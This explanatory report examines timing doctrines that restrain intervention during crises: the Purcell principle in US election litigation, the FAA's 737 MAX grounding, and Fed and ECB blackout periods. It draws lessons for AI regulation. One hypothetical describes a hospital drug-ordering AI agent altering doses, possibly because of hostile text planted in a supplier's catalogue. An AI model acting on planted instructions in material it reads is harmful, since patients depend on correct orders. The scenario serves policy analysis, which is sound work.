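# Timing doctrines that restrain intervention during live crises, and their lessons for AI governance

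## What a timing doctrine is and what it restrains

A timing doctrine is a rule or settled practice that limits what an institution may do based on when it would act, regardless of the action's merits. US federal courts avoid changing election rules shortly before a vote, central bankers stop discussing policy before they set interest rates, and judges defer more to governments in wartime than in peacetime. Each holds back when the pressure to intervene is greatest. In June 2026, the US government suspended two models made by the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic, which made it a practical question whether AI regulators should ever do the same.

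On 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before a general election, federal judge Xavier Rodriguez held parts of a Texas voting law unlawful. Federal law allows a voter who needs help because of blindness, disability or illiteracy to choose almost anyone as a helper. Texas had made helpers swear a longer oath and fill in disclosure forms, under threat of prison. Rodriguez left the oath and the forms in use until after the vote because a late change might confuse voters, and a week later he suspended the rest of his ruling too. He explained both steps in the *Order on Motion for Stay of the Court's Permanent Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2024). Democracy Docket's *Federal Judge Strikes Down Key Provisions of Texas's Omnibus Voter Suppression Law* (2024) pointed out that anyone who broke the Texas provisions before 6 November could still face prosecution.

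The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in the United States on 13 March 2019, three days after one crashed in Ethiopia and killed all 157 people aboard. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. The FAA's acting administrator did not claim to know what had gone wrong. The agency based its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), on similarities between the two flights and "the possibility of a shared cause".

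The judge waited even though he had held a full trial and reached a firm conclusion, while the regulator acted at once on a suspicion. Confidence about the merits cannot explain the difference. (The appeals court reversed the judge's ruling in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2026, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *La Union v. Abbott* (2026). In the appeals court's view, waiting spared Texas an order that should never have been issued.) The explanation has to come from the kind of act each official was considering and the harm delay would do.

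Both decisions came during a live crisis, meaning a period when harm or a decisive event is under way or imminent and the facts are still coming in. Scholars of crisis management define a crisis more narrowly. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) requires a serious threat to a system's basic structures or values, time pressure, and deep uncertainty. "Live crisis" also covers an ordinary election, which doesn't threaten basic structures but puts officials under much the same pressure because it happens on a fixed day and is hard to rerun.

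This report uses "timing doctrine" as a working label. The closest concept in legal scholarship is the timing rule. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (2007), which focuses mainly on legislatures, Gersen and Posner argue that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content because it determines who benefits and who is burdened, and that good timing rules can curb self-serving officials and poor deliberation. A timing doctrine is meant to address some of the same problems, but it also applies to courts, central banks and regulators, and only for a limited time, called the freeze period.

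### Four kinds of intervention

"Intervention" covers at least four acts, and a reason for delaying one of them may have no bearing on another.

A rule change alters the general rules that people have planned around, as rewriting the oath on every Texas ballot envelope would have done. It affects people who have done nothing wrong and may not have heard about it, and it usually outlasts the events that prompted it.

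A stop order commands a particular party to halt or withdraw something already in operation. The FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX is an imperfect example. It resembled a general rule because it covered every US operator of two aircraft models, and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, printed it under "Rules and Regulations". But the order used a power that Congress had already granted, applied to identified machines, and did not change the general standards for certifying aircraft. Some twenty months later, the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) lifted the emergency order, and a lasting rule took its place. That rule was an airworthiness directive, which is binding for a type of aircraft, and it required repairs before the existing fleet could fly again.

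Officials can also make public statements, which change nobody's legal duties but still affect what people do. Before the grounding, the FAA had been reaffirming that the 737 MAX was safe while dozens of other countries banned it, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). A week after the grounding, the FAA (2019) wrote to foreign aviation authorities explaining the order and confirming that it remained in effect. The agency had the same powers in both weeks. A regulator that has publicly vouched for a product may find it harder to stop that product later, which is one reason to ask whether a freeze should cover official statements.

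The fourth act is giving judgment, in which a court decides what existing law requires. A court can separate its judgment from the remedy, as Rodriguez did when he ruled in October but postponed the ruling's effect until after the vote. It can also choose when to decide at all. *Deciding When To Decide* (Bruhl, 2011) examined how courts handle pending cases while the law is in transition and found that their choices depend so much on context that general rules may be undesirable.

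A single document can contain more than one of these acts, and lawyers then dispute which is which. Rodriguez's first ruling left the printed forms alone, since changing them was a rule change that could wait, but it barred prosecutions immediately, which was closer to a stop order addressed to prosecutors. He reasoned that prosecutions are "removed in space and time from the mechanics and procedures of voting". Four days later the appeals court suspended a similar order of his about paid canvassers, reasoning that the canvassing law protected the privacy of people voting by mail and was therefore part of the voting process. Rodriguez disagreed at length but deferred because he could find no principled distinction between the two orders. His position was also weakened by his own finding that the Texas provisions were unlawful, which rested partly on evidence that the threat of prosecution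 changed how people voted. Lifting that threat in the last weeks before the election would presumably have changed it too. Whether a doctrine against confusing voters should cover that kind of change is a separate question with no obvious answer.

To illustrate the separation, suppose a company sells an AI agent that orders drugs for hospital pharmacies. On a Monday, three hospitals report that the agent has altered doses. The cause could be a faulty update, hostile text planted in a supplier's catalogue, or a weakness that all such agents share. The regulator already has testing rules for forty developers and a statutory power to withdraw a product it reasonably believes is dangerous. By Wednesday, an official has drafted two measures: a new test that all forty developers must pass within ten days, and an order requiring this one company to switch off ordering.

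There are good reasons to delay the new test. Nobody knows the cause, so the test may look for the wrong fault. The other thirty-nine developers have built products and signed contracts under the current rules, and nobody has time to consult them. A bad test written in a panic could also stay in force for years.

Hardly any of this counts against the order. Ignorance of the cause even favours it, since the regulator can order a stop without specifying a remedy, as a rule would have to. One reason does still apply, because hospitals that depend on the agent must go back to ordering by hand, and pharmacists make mistakes too. The regulator has to weigh that harm, but it comes from this particular order, and the regulator can reduce it, for instance by letting hospitals keep the agent for stock counts. The distinction between orders and rules also has a limit, since shutting down an underlying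 model on which two hundred other products run would upset nearly as many plans as a new rule. The legal label is only a rough guide to what matters, which is how many people have to change course and how quickly.

In the example, the regulator already had a suitable power. If it had none and a minister used a statute on contaminated food instead, that would be improvised intervention, meaning action in a crisis under powers or standards not designed for that kind of case. The alternative is a preset emergency procedure, fixed before the crisis. It specifies who may act, how far, for how long and under what review, as well as a trigger, the condition that officials must find met before they use it. The FAA's emergency power had some of these features. Its trigger was a finding that an air safety emergency existed, and anyone with a substantial interest had sixty days to ask a federal appeals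 court to review the order.

### What restraint is not

A court or regulator that holds back under a timing doctrine can still be working on the problem, as a 2022 Georgia case shows. Voters had challenged the state's new district maps as diluting Black votes. After a six-day hearing, Judge Steve Jones found that they were likely to prove parts of the maps unlawful, but he refused to block the maps for that year's elections. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Order Following Coordinated Hearing on Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2022) explains that candidates were due to start registering within days, counties had booked polling places, and state staff had begun work on more than 2,000 versions of the ballot. Jones kept the case moving towards trial and warned both sides not to read his refusal as a forecast of the result.

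In 2023 the court ruled against the maps. In *Alpha Phi Alpha Fraternity, Inc. v. Secretary, State of Georgia* (2026), a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit vacated that ruling and ordered a new review because the Supreme Court had since changed the law on such claims, as Fox 5 Atlanta's *Federal court orders new review of Georgia voting maps* reported. Restraint of this kind differs from inaction because somebody decides on it, gives a reason and keeps working. It still has a downside, since Georgians voted in 2022 under maps that a judge thought were probably unlawful in part, and no later ruling can undo that election.

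A timing doctrine also differs from deference, which concerns who should decide rather than when. A court defers when it accepts another body's judgment without fully testing it. Rodriguez, by contrast, heard the evidence, rejected the state's position and then waited. In practice the two often occur together, above all in wartime, and a government that wants deference may find it convenient to ask for delay.

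A timing doctrine restrains the institution that makes or enforces the rules, whereas a moratorium on the regulated activity stops companies from building, flying or selling. The grounding of the 737 MAX was a moratorium on flying one kind of aircraft; a freeze on new aviation rules would have let the planes keep flying. A call for a "pause" in AI could mean either, so it matters who would have to pause. A person can consistently want developers to stop training larger models and regulators to leave the testing rules alone during an incident.

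### Reliance and the constancy of law

The main argument for holding back is that people have relied on the current rules in making plans and investments. This argument draws on an older idea about what law is for. In *The Morality of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described eight ways to fail to make law. Rules fail if they are not general, if nobody publishes them, if they apply to the past, if they are obscure, contradictory or impossible to obey, if they change too often, or if officials ignore them. INFLIBNET's course text *Lon L. Fuller* quotes the line "A law that changes every day is worse than no law" in discussing the seventh failure, changing rules too often.

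Rules must stay constant because they guide conduct by letting people know beforehand what will follow from their choices. If a rule may change before the consequences arrive, people cannot use it to choose.

Fuller objected to frequent rule changes, whereas timing doctrines deal with late ones. A single change can also defeat guidance, as thoroughly as daily changes would, if it comes after people have committed themselves. A county clerk who has booked a church hall for a vote on 24 May gains nothing from learning in April that the vote is in June. Like a retroactive change, a late one wastes a choice that was sensible when the clerk made it.

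Constancy alone does not settle the matter, because Fuller also required officials to act in line with the declared law. If Rodriguez read federal law correctly, that requirement favored immediate change in Texas. Witnesses before him included voters with disabilities who had gone without help because they feared for their helpers. When election officials' plans were protected, the harm from waiting fell on those voters.

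It can be just as hard to say which rules people were relying on. A timing doctrine protects the status quo, meaning the rules in force at some chosen moment, and the parties often dispute which moment to use. In Texas, the status quo could mean the state law, then three years old, or the federal right to a chosen helper, which dates from 1982. Governments can also create the reliance that later protects their rules from challenge. In the summer of 2021, some Georgia election officials asked for a later primary, but the legislature did not move it. The governor signed the maps on 30 December, and the first challengers sued within hours. By the end of February, the state's election calendar had left too little time to block the maps, whether or not anyone intended this.

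Reliance can also shape an intervention without preventing it. The FAA let aircraft already in the air finish their flights but barred them from taking off again, and it allowed for permits to move empty planes to storage.

### Five questions for any timing doctrine

Doctrines from such different fields are hard to compare by their slogans. Five questions bring out how they differ.

1. Whom does the doctrine restrain? It may bind a lower court and leave a higher one free, or silence a committee's members but not the minister who appoints them. If someone else holds the same power, the freeze may only move the decision to that person.

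2. From which act does it restrain them? A doctrine that makes sense for rule changes can spread by loose wording to stop orders, statements or judgments, where its reasons may be much weaker.

3. When does the freeze period begin? A fixed date is easy to see and easy to exploit, since anyone can rush a measure through the day before. A standard such as "close to the event" is harder to exploit but gives more discretion to whoever applies it.

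4. When does it end? Elections have dates. Wars and software failures generally do not, and restraint with no end becomes a permanent defence of the status quo. The same question applies to the interventions themselves. Some carry a sunset, a date on which the measure lapses unless someone renews it. Others set a restart condition, which states what a party must show before a halted activity may resume. The FAA's order had no sunset; it was to last until the agency rescinded or modified it.

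5. What overrides it? A workable doctrine needs an escape clause, a term that allows departure under stated conditions and at a stated cost. The details matter a good deal: how grave and how certain the harm must be, who decides, and whether they must give reasons in public. If the clause is too loose, the doctrine restrains nobody. If there is none, officials will break the doctrine the first time that obeying it looks intolerable, and they will be improvising when they do.

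## The Purcell principle: courts and election rules close to a vote

The judges who held back in Georgia in 2022 and in Texas in 2024 applied the Purcell principle, under which federal courts ordinarily do not change a state's election rules shortly before a vote. The name comes from an unsigned US Supreme Court opinion of October 2006, which has only a few sentences on timing.

### The Arizona order

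In 2004, Arizona voters approved Proposition 200, which required people to prove their citizenship when registering to vote and show identification when voting on election day. A voter without identification could cast a provisional ballot and return with identification within five business days, and early voters did not need any. Arizona was then one of the places that needed federal approval to change their voting rules, which it received in May 2005. Residents, Indian tribes and community groups sued a year later.

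On 11 September 2006, the trial judge refused to block the law for that November's election, without yet giving her reasons. The challengers appealed. On 5 October, thirty-three days before the vote, two appeals judges issued a four-sentence injunction, a court order barring Arizona from enforcing the law until the appeal was over. They gave no reasons, and the written arguments were not due to finish until two weeks after the election. The trial judge issued her findings on 12 October. She thought the challengers might succeed on some points but had not shown a strong likelihood of it. The next day, according to the Supreme Court's docket, *No. 06-532* (2006), county officials asked the justices for help. On 20 October the justices threw out the injunction.

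In *Purcell v. Gonzalez* (2006), the Supreme Court objected mainly that the appeals judges had shown no deference to the trial judge's decision. It also wrote that court orders affecting elections, "especially conflicting orders", can confuse voters and give them a reason to stay away, and that this risk grows as the election approaches. The Court acknowledged that the appeals judges might have moved fast because of this same risk. It added that Arizona needed clear guidance and that there was not enough time to resolve the disputed facts. It took no position on whether the Arizona law was valid.

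Justice John Paul Stevens agreed, writing separately that letting the election go ahead under the law would give courts better evidence of how many people the law kept from voting and how much fraud there was to prevent. But some of that evidence would come from voters being turned away.

According to the Federal Judicial Center's *González v. Arizona*, the appeals court held in 2012 that federal registration law overrode Arizona's proof-of-citizenship procedure but not its identification rule, and the Supreme Court then agreed about registration.

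### From Wisconsin to Alabama

*Playing the Purcell Game*, Deschler's August 2026 article for voting-rights litigators, identifies three grounds in the Arizona order: the record was incomplete, the trial judge had refused the injunction, and the election was imminent. By the end of 2014, only imminence still mattered. That year the justices issued a stay (an order suspending another court's ruling) against an Ohio injunction even though the trial judge had granted it, and they let an appeals court stay a final injunction in Texas even though it rested on an extensive record.

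Two Wisconsin cases from the first year of the pandemic gave the principle its modern form. In the first, a district judge extended the deadline for ballots to arrive in the spring primaries. The Supreme Court stayed the order at the Republican Party's request, writing that lower federal courts should not normally change the rules "on the eve of an election". In the autumn, another federal order changed Wisconsin's rules for returning ballots, an appeals court stayed it, and the justices left the stay in place. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, explaining his vote, wrote that state legislatures may change their own rules "in the late innings" and answer for the consequences, but a federal court should not "swoop in" and do the same. His argument depends on who has the authority to make late changes rather than on the voter confusion that concerned the Court in its 2006 opinion, since voters are presumably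 just as confused whoever changes the rules.

Justice Kavanaugh went further in *Merrill v. Milligan* (2022). On 24 January that year, three federal judges found that Alabama's new congressional map probably violated the Voting Rights Act, the main federal law against racial discrimination in elections, and ordered a second district with a Black majority. Two weeks later the Supreme Court stayed the ruling. The general election was nine months away, though absentee voting in the primary was due to start in about seven weeks. The Court did not explain the stay, and Schmidt (2024) points out in *Disrupting Election Day* that the only rationale came from Kavanaugh's concurrence, which one other justice joined.

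Kavanaugh conceded that readers could take the Court's earlier opinions to mean that a federal court may never block a state election law close to a vote. He proposed an escape clause instead. A court could still order a late change if the challengers met four conditions:

1. The merits are "entirely clearcut" in their favour. The ordinary test for an injunction before trial asks only whether they are likely to win.

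2. They would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. The ordinary test has the same requirement, and it screens out few voting cases, because no later ruling can rerun an election.

3. They did not unduly delay bringing the complaint. This is aimed at people who save a suit for the last moment. Kavanaugh set no matching condition for a state that passes its law late or drags out the case.

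4. The change is at least feasible before the election "without significant cost, confusion, or hardship". The best evidence on this usually comes from election officials, who tend to be the defendants.

The ordinary test also requires a judge to weigh the harm to each side and the public interest. Kavanaugh's list has no such step, so a challenge to a rule that shuts out a hundred thousand voters faces the same standard as a challenge to one that shuts out fifty, if both violations are equally clear. It is still unsettled whether his test governs, since most of the justices have not adopted it.

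Alabama held its 2022 election under the disputed map and sent six Republicans and one Democrat to the House of Representatives. In June 2023, a majority of the Supreme Court agreed with the trial judges that the map was unlawful. Alabama held no special elections, so its voters did not vote under a lawful map until 2024. The challengers' claim was correct, but that alone did not satisfy the first condition.

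### Testing the premises

The case for the principle rests on four premises. Late changes confuse voters, some of whom then stay home. They also burden election officials, who may then make mistakes. A court known to grant late relief encourages people to delay suing for tactical reasons. Finally, late court action causes these harms, so courts can prevent them by waiting.

Courts have offered little evidence for the first premise. The justices cited no study, survey or testimony for it in 2006, and Schmidt notes that they left open whether anyone must show that voters will in fact be confused. In a 2022 dispute over city council districts in Jacksonville, Florida, a federal appeals court called voter confusion the primary reason for the principle, then found it lacking. A useful study would compare turnout in places where a court changed a rule late with turnout in similar places where none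 did. It would also have to separate the effect of the change's timing from the effect of its content. An order lifting an identification rule might confuse some people while letting others vote who otherwise could not, and the 2006 opinion mentions only the first group when it discusses timing.

Confusion also depends on what a voter has to do. A voter who hasn't heard about an identification rule may arrive without ID. A voter whose district has been redrawn has much less to do, since her ballot already carries the right names. Yet courts have extended the freeze period furthest in redistricting cases. Candidates have the most to lose from a late map. Kavanaugh noted in *Merrill* that some potential candidates did not know which district they lived in, which is a real problem but a different one from voters staying home.

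The premise that officials need time to carry out a change has much better support. In Georgia in 2022, for example, preparations were already under way. In Alabama, Kavanaugh thought even "heroic efforts" by local officials would probably not avoid chaos. But how much time officials need is a factual matter, and it varies with the rule. A county can stop asking for identification sooner than it can redraw its precincts, for example.

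As for tactical delay, the Arizona challengers waited about a year after federal approval, and a court could reasonably hold that against them. But the first Georgia challengers sued immediately and still ran out of time. The principle also rewards delay by defendants. A state that expects to lose can use the challenged rule for another election if it prolongs the case until the freeze period begins, and Deschler observes that most defendants will want to avoid naming a deadline before trial for this reason.

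The last premise, that courts can prevent the harm by waiting, looks weaker if a stay also counts as a court order. Arizona required voters to show identification until 5 October 2006, when an appeals court blocked the requirement. The Supreme Court lifted that injunction on 20 October, changing the rules a second time eighteen days before the vote. Deschler finds that the justices have tended to treat only injunctions as changing the rules, even though the Court's main warning in 2006 was about conflicting orders. If the aim were to spare voters a second change, an appeals court would sometimes have to leave a mistaken injunction in place until after the election.

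### A start date that moves

Nobody has said when the freeze period begins. Deschler traced how far before an election the lower court had acted in each case where the Supreme Court invoked the principle or a justice relied on it. The gap has widened, though not steadily:

| Case | What the lower court blocked | Time left before the general election |
|---|---|---|
| *Purcell* (Arizona, 2006) | Identification and citizenship rules | 33 days |
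| *Husted* (Ohio, 2014) | Limits on early voting | About two months |
| *Merrill* (Alabama, 2022) | Congressional map | More than nine months |
| *Robinson* (Louisiana, 2024) | Congressional map | About six months |
| *Abbott* (Texas, 2025) | Congressional map | Nearly a year |

The restricted period before an election has grown partly because courts have counted back from events earlier than election day, such as the start of absentee voting or a candidate filing deadline. In October 2025, a federal appeals court froze an Alabama county commission map more than a year before the election by counting back from the date by which candidates had to live in their districts.

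A 2025 Texas case showed that the Purcell principle gives courts no way to choose between two accurate descriptions of how close an election is. Texas redrew its congressional map that year, in the middle of the decade, under pressure from President Donald Trump. Three federal judges blocked the new map as an unconstitutional gerrymander, one that unlawfully favours or disfavours some group of voters. In December the Supreme Court stayed their ruling, partly because it came too close to the election, and faulted the judges for inserting themselves into "an active primary campaign". Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Texas needed certainty about its map. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, pointed out that election day was eleven months away.

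Counting from earlier deadlines also gives the state some control over how long it is protected. If a legislature moves the filing date two months earlier, the freeze also starts two months earlier.

### Which rules, and who may change them

Judges also disagree about which rules count as the status quo that *Purcell* protects. In 2020, North Carolina's elections board changed the state's ballot rules during the pandemic, and challengers asked the federal appeals court to block the change. The majority refused, treating the board's new rule as the status quo and citing *Purcell* as a reason to leave it alone. Three dissenting judges argued that the principle should protect the legislature's rules from late changes by state agencies and state courts, as well as by federal courts.

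The same dispute arose in Alabama and Louisiana in 2026, this time over changes made by legislatures. On 29 April, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court narrowed the test for whether a map dilutes minority votes under the Voting Rights Act, which put court-ordered maps across the South in doubt. Early voting had already begun in Louisiana, but on 30 April the governor suspended the state's primaries for the House of Representatives so that legislators could redraw the districts.

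Alabama had been preparing to vote under the map that the courts ordered after the state lost in 2023. In May, eight days before the primary, the Supreme Court lifted the order requiring that map and sent the case back for reconsideration. The governor promptly set special elections in four districts so that the state could use its own map. On 26 May, the trial judges blocked the state's map, finding intentional discrimination. They had the record of a trial with over twenty witnesses that lasted more than two weeks, whereas the appeals judges in 2006 had acted without any findings. In early June, the Supreme Court stayed the trial judges' order. The majority wrote that federal courts should not impose changes close to an election, but that "States are free to decide for themselves" whether late changes serve them.

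Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the state had caused the confusion and that the trial judges had tried to prevent a late change. The facts supported her. Officials, candidates and voters had all been preparing for the court-ordered map, so if the reason for restraint is to protect reliance, that was a reason to keep the map. The majority protected the state's power to choose its map, even though this disrupted the plans people had made.

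The restraint therefore stops a federal court from changing the rules late, but a legislature can make the same change on the same day, even though its officials will face the same printing deadlines. The restraint may even encourage late legislation, because a law passed inside the freeze period is harder to challenge before the vote. According to Deschler, at least five states redrew their districts between the Louisiana ruling and mid-July, some after suspending primaries that were under way.

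### The mail-ballot rule of 2026

No one had tested how the principle applies when the federal government makes the late change. Vladeck (2026), in *247. Should Purcell Apply to the Federal Government?*, found that in twenty years the Supreme Court had used it only to protect state or local rules. A test soon came in March 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order that, among other things, directed the US Postal Service to write a new rule on ballots sent by mail.

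States sued within days. On 24 August, the Supreme Court stayed an early injunction in their favour, reasoning that the president had only given "an internal directive" to his subordinates (JURIST, *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order*, 2026). The justices warned that the measures carrying out the directive might still be unlawful (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges*, 2026).

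The Postal Service issued its final rule at about the same time. Just Security's *The Simplest Way for the Supreme Court to Rule* (2026) counted nine conditions that election offices would have to meet before the Postal Service would deliver a blank ballot. The most demanding required offices to enter every mail voter's name and address, with two unique barcodes, in an online portal that was not yet running in early September. Some small rural offices could not print the barcodes. The country has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions. Some states were due to start mailing ballots on 4 September, and that day Judge Indira Talwani, in Massachusetts, blocked the rule for the 2026 election.

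The Supreme Court refused the government's request for a stay on 14 September, fifty days before the vote. In *United States Postal Service v. California* (2026), the majority wrote that the government was unlikely to win on the merits and that the balance of harms did not favour a stay. The majority did not mention *Purcell*. Kavanaugh agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He thought there was "at least a fair prospect" that the Postal Service had the power to make the rule, but concluded that applying it in 2026 would be unlawful because state and local officials lacked the time to carry it out. Alito and Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that Congress had given the Postal Service broad authority over the mail and left courts little room to review its use. Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks efforts to stop mail voting this fall* (2026) noted that a second district judge, in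 Washington, had meanwhile paused the rule too.

Kavanaugh's reason closely resembles his fourth condition in *Merrill*, but here he applied it to the body making the rule rather than to a court blocking one. Vladeck (2026), in *250. What We Learned from USPS v. California*, suggests that Kavanaugh may have relied on administrative law to avoid explaining why *Purcell* did not count against Talwani, who had blocked an election rule about two months before a vote. Vladeck is guessing at Kavanaugh's motive, but the tension he identifies is real. Only one justice rested his vote on lateness alone, so the case does not establish a freeze on federal rule-makers.

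The evidence about burdens on officials was unusually full. Talwani collected accounts from many jurisdictions that could not comply in time, and according to Just Security, the government did not rebut them. ABC News' *Supreme Court lifts a cloud over midterms, letting mail ballots flow* (2026) reported that election officials agreed such large changes so close to a general election would be chaotic and nearly impossible to carry out. Utah's Republican chief election officer welcomed the certainty, as did her Democratic counterparts in California and Oregon. Roughly a third of American voters use mail ballots.

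The case also showed that timing rules can leave challengers very little time to get relief. In August the justices held that the states had sued too early, because no final rule bound them yet. If the justices had then applied *Purcell* to protect the federal rule, the states would have been too late by early September, and a court could have helped them for two weeks at most.

### The defence from state authority

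Schmidt offers the most developed defence of the principle. He argues that federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states, explains the decided cases, and that the official rationale of preventing confusion does not. On his account, decisions about election procedure belong primarily to the states, so a federal court should hold back when its order would disrupt a state's running of its own election. The principle applies only when a federal order would cause the disruption. A court can therefore issue an order that causes no disruption, even in October, and the principle does not stop a state from disrupting its own election.

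On this account the one-sidedness is deliberate, because the principle allocates authority and was never a general ban on late changes. Kavanaugh's point about responsibility supports this account, since voters can punish legislators for a botched election but cannot remove a federal judge. The account also fits the mail-ballot case, decided two years after Schmidt wrote, in which a federal agency was disrupting elections that the states had already organised. It also partly answers the charge of partisanship. Schmidt quotes Vladeck's view that the Court uses the principle to help Republicans, but he also notes that the 2024 Louisiana order appeared to help Democrats. In February 2026, the justices likewise refused to block California's new congressional map, in a case that Deschler describes as mirroring the Texas one, and the state's choice prevailed in both cases.

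The defence has limits. State authority over elections is subject to the Constitution and federal law, including the Voting Rights Act, so that authority can justify a delay in enforcing a voter's rights but not a permanent exemption. Accountability at the polls is also a poor safeguard when the late change is a new map, because the map affects which legislators voters can remove. If disruption is the test, states should have to prove it. The disruption may be obvious thirty-three days before an election, but a state that says it cannot change a map eleven months before one should have to provide evidence from the people who print the ballots.

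### Settling the deadline before the merits

Deschler treats the principle as a fixed feature of election law and proposes that challengers ask the court to determine, before it decides who is right, the last date on which the state could still carry out a new map. The court can then schedule the trial to finish by that date. Officials would have as much time as they do now, and everyone would learn the deadline before it has passed.

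The Jacksonville case is the model. The city told the trial court that it needed final district boundaries by 16 December 2022 to hold its March 2023 elections, and the judge planned the schedule backwards from that date. She blocked the council map on 12 October. The city then asked the appeals court for a stay, arguing that the election was too close, but the appeals judges refused and held the city to the date it had given. They had a recent warning from a Georgia case. Three months earlier, officials there had told a trial court that its schedule left enough time for a remedy, then lost and obtained a stay on appeal anyway. The Supreme Court overturned that stay because the state could not fairly go back on what it had said.

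If a state does not volunteer a date, Deschler suggests three ways to get one. Challengers can file a motion asking the judge to set it, ask the state in discovery, or raise it when the court first discusses the schedule. A motion binds the state most firmly and can come early enough to shape the timetable. A discovery answer may arrive after the judge has fixed the trial date. A scheduling discussion commits the parties to little, though it would weaken a later claim of surprise.

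In both successful cases, the defendants had supplied the date or accepted the schedule. No court has yet held a state to a date it contested. A state could refuse to answer or name a date too early for any trial to meet, and Deschler accepts that judges might not enforce what the parties agree to. He advises trying the method first in strong cases, filed quickly, before judges likely to be receptive.

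Even so, an early deadline would fix much of what is wrong with the start date. A court now decides what counts as too close to the election only after the ruling, when it knows who won. With an early deadline, both sides would have months to dispute the date with evidence from election officials. The deadline would not bind legislatures, however. A state that told a court in June that it needed a final map by December could still pass a new one in January, and under the Supreme Court's reasoning in the Alabama case, a federal judge could not block the new map merely for being late.

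## Central-bank silence before interest-rate decisions

Central banks observe a timing doctrine that starts and stops at exact times, whereas nobody can say in advance when the Purcell principle begins to apply. The officials who set US interest rates stopped discussing rates and the economy in public at the start of Saturday 28 November 2026, and they may resume at the end of Thursday 10 December, the day after their meeting finishes. Cloud Y (2026) worked out these dates in *The Curious Case of the Vanished FOMC Blackout Schedule* from the written rule of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank.

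The Fed calls this a blackout period, and the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets rates for the euro area, calls it a quiet period. The ECB used the word "purdah" until 2014 but dropped it because of its gender connotations, according to the bank's *What is the quiet period?* (2016). Both banks restrict what officials say but still let them make their decision, which at the Fed happens in the middle of the blackout period.

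### What the rules say

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. The Federal Reserve's seven governors and five of its twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents vote, and the other seven presidents take part without a vote. The *FOMC Policy on External Communications of Committee Participants* (2026), which the committee reaffirmed on 27 January 2026, applies to all nineteen participants. During a blackout, they must not express views about "macroeconomic developments or monetary policy issues" to members of the public, whether in speeches or private conversations. Telling a member of the public that hiring looks weak would therefore break the rule, even if the official didn't mention rates.

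The Federal Reserve's blackout starts at 12:00 a.m. Eastern Time on the second Saturday before a regularly scheduled meeting and ends at 11:59 p.m. on the day after it. It lasts thirteen days for the usual Tuesday and Wednesday meeting. If the preceding Friday is a federal holiday, the blackout starts that Friday. Under an earlier policy for Fed staff, it began on the Tuesday of the week before the meeting. Telegin, a doctoral researcher at the Higher School of Economics, dates the longer version to 2017 and calculates that blackouts cover 28% of the year at the Fed and 15% at the ECB.

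Under a companion policy for Fed staff, the committee's staff officers, and anyone who knows the contents of the most restricted papers for the last or next meeting, may not offer the public any view or analysis of monetary policy. Other staff may repeat analysis that the Fed cleared and published before the blackout began. The Fed still publishes routine statistics, though a release that involves staff judgment needs written approval from the chair or a Reserve Bank president. Staff can talk to banks and traders to carry out market operations and gather information, and can exchange views with the Treasury, foreign central banks and the International Monetary Fund. The Fed can therefore use most of the channels it would need to manage an emergency during a blackout.

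People with knowledge of those restricted papers may not trade securities on the same dates. Senior officials face a further trading ban that is triggered by a live crisis and has no fixed dates, so the Fed's general counsel, after consulting the chair, has to decide when a "financial market stress period" begins and ends. During that period, these officials may make only trades they had already cleared.

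The ECB's quiet period is shorter. Under the version of the ECB's *Guiding principles for external communication for high-level officials* in force in September 2025, it covers the seven days before each scheduled monetary policy meeting. It binds members of the Governing Council, which sets euro-area rates, and their alternates. Their public remarks must not influence expectations about the coming decision, and they may not discuss monetary policy with the media, market participants or other outside interests. Anyone who does so inadvertently must immediately tell the communications and compliance offices. Talks with public authorities are exempt. The ban on public remarks depends on their likely effect, so a Council member can still give a speech about the economy if it would not shift expectations, whereas a Fed official has to avoid the subject altogether. The ECB's rule gives speakers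 more freedom, but it also leaves more room for dispute about what counts as a breach.

### Acting during the silence

The FOMC was due to meet on 17 and 18 March 2020, so its blackout began on Saturday 7 March. The coronavirus pandemic was shutting down much of the economy, and on Sunday 15 March, the ninth day of the blackout, the committee held an emergency meeting in place of the scheduled one. It cut its target for short-term interest rates by one percentage point, to between 0 and 0.25 per cent. The chair, Jerome Powell, explained the decision to reporters that evening.

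Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, after a run by its depositors. The Fed's blackout before its 21–22 March rate meeting began on Saturday 11 March. The next day, the Fed announced a new lending facility. Banks could borrow for up to a year against the face value of their bonds, even though many of those bonds had lost market value as rates rose. The Fed's Board of Governors created the facility under its emergency lending power, with the Treasury's approval, and the FOMC did not have to vote.

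Neither step broke the blackout. The policy requires individuals to keep their views to themselves, but the Fed can still make and announce decisions. Even in an ordinary month, the committee's statement and the chair's press conference fall inside the blackout. The doctrine therefore does much less harm than the Purcell principle, which can leave voters under a rule that may be unlawful because a judge holds back before an election. No bank is deprived of a loan because a Fed governor says nothing for thirteen days.

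### The evidence on remarks before a meeting

*Purdah* (Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2008) tests the usual justification for silence by comparing how financial markets reacted to Fed officials' statements in the silent period before FOMC meetings and at other times. Short-term interest rates responded three to four times more strongly in the silent period. Statements also increased market volatility in that period but reduced it at other times.

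The volatility result is the more telling of the two. A large move in rates isn't harmful in itself, since prices ought to move when traders learn something, and traders care most about the Fed's intentions just before a decision. The case for withholding remarks is stronger if they start to unsettle a market they normally calm. But the sample is odd because officials were supposed to be keeping quiet. Those who spoke may have had something unusual to say, and traders may have reacted partly to anyone speaking at all. The comparison therefore can't show what would happen if every official talked freely up to the day of the meeting.

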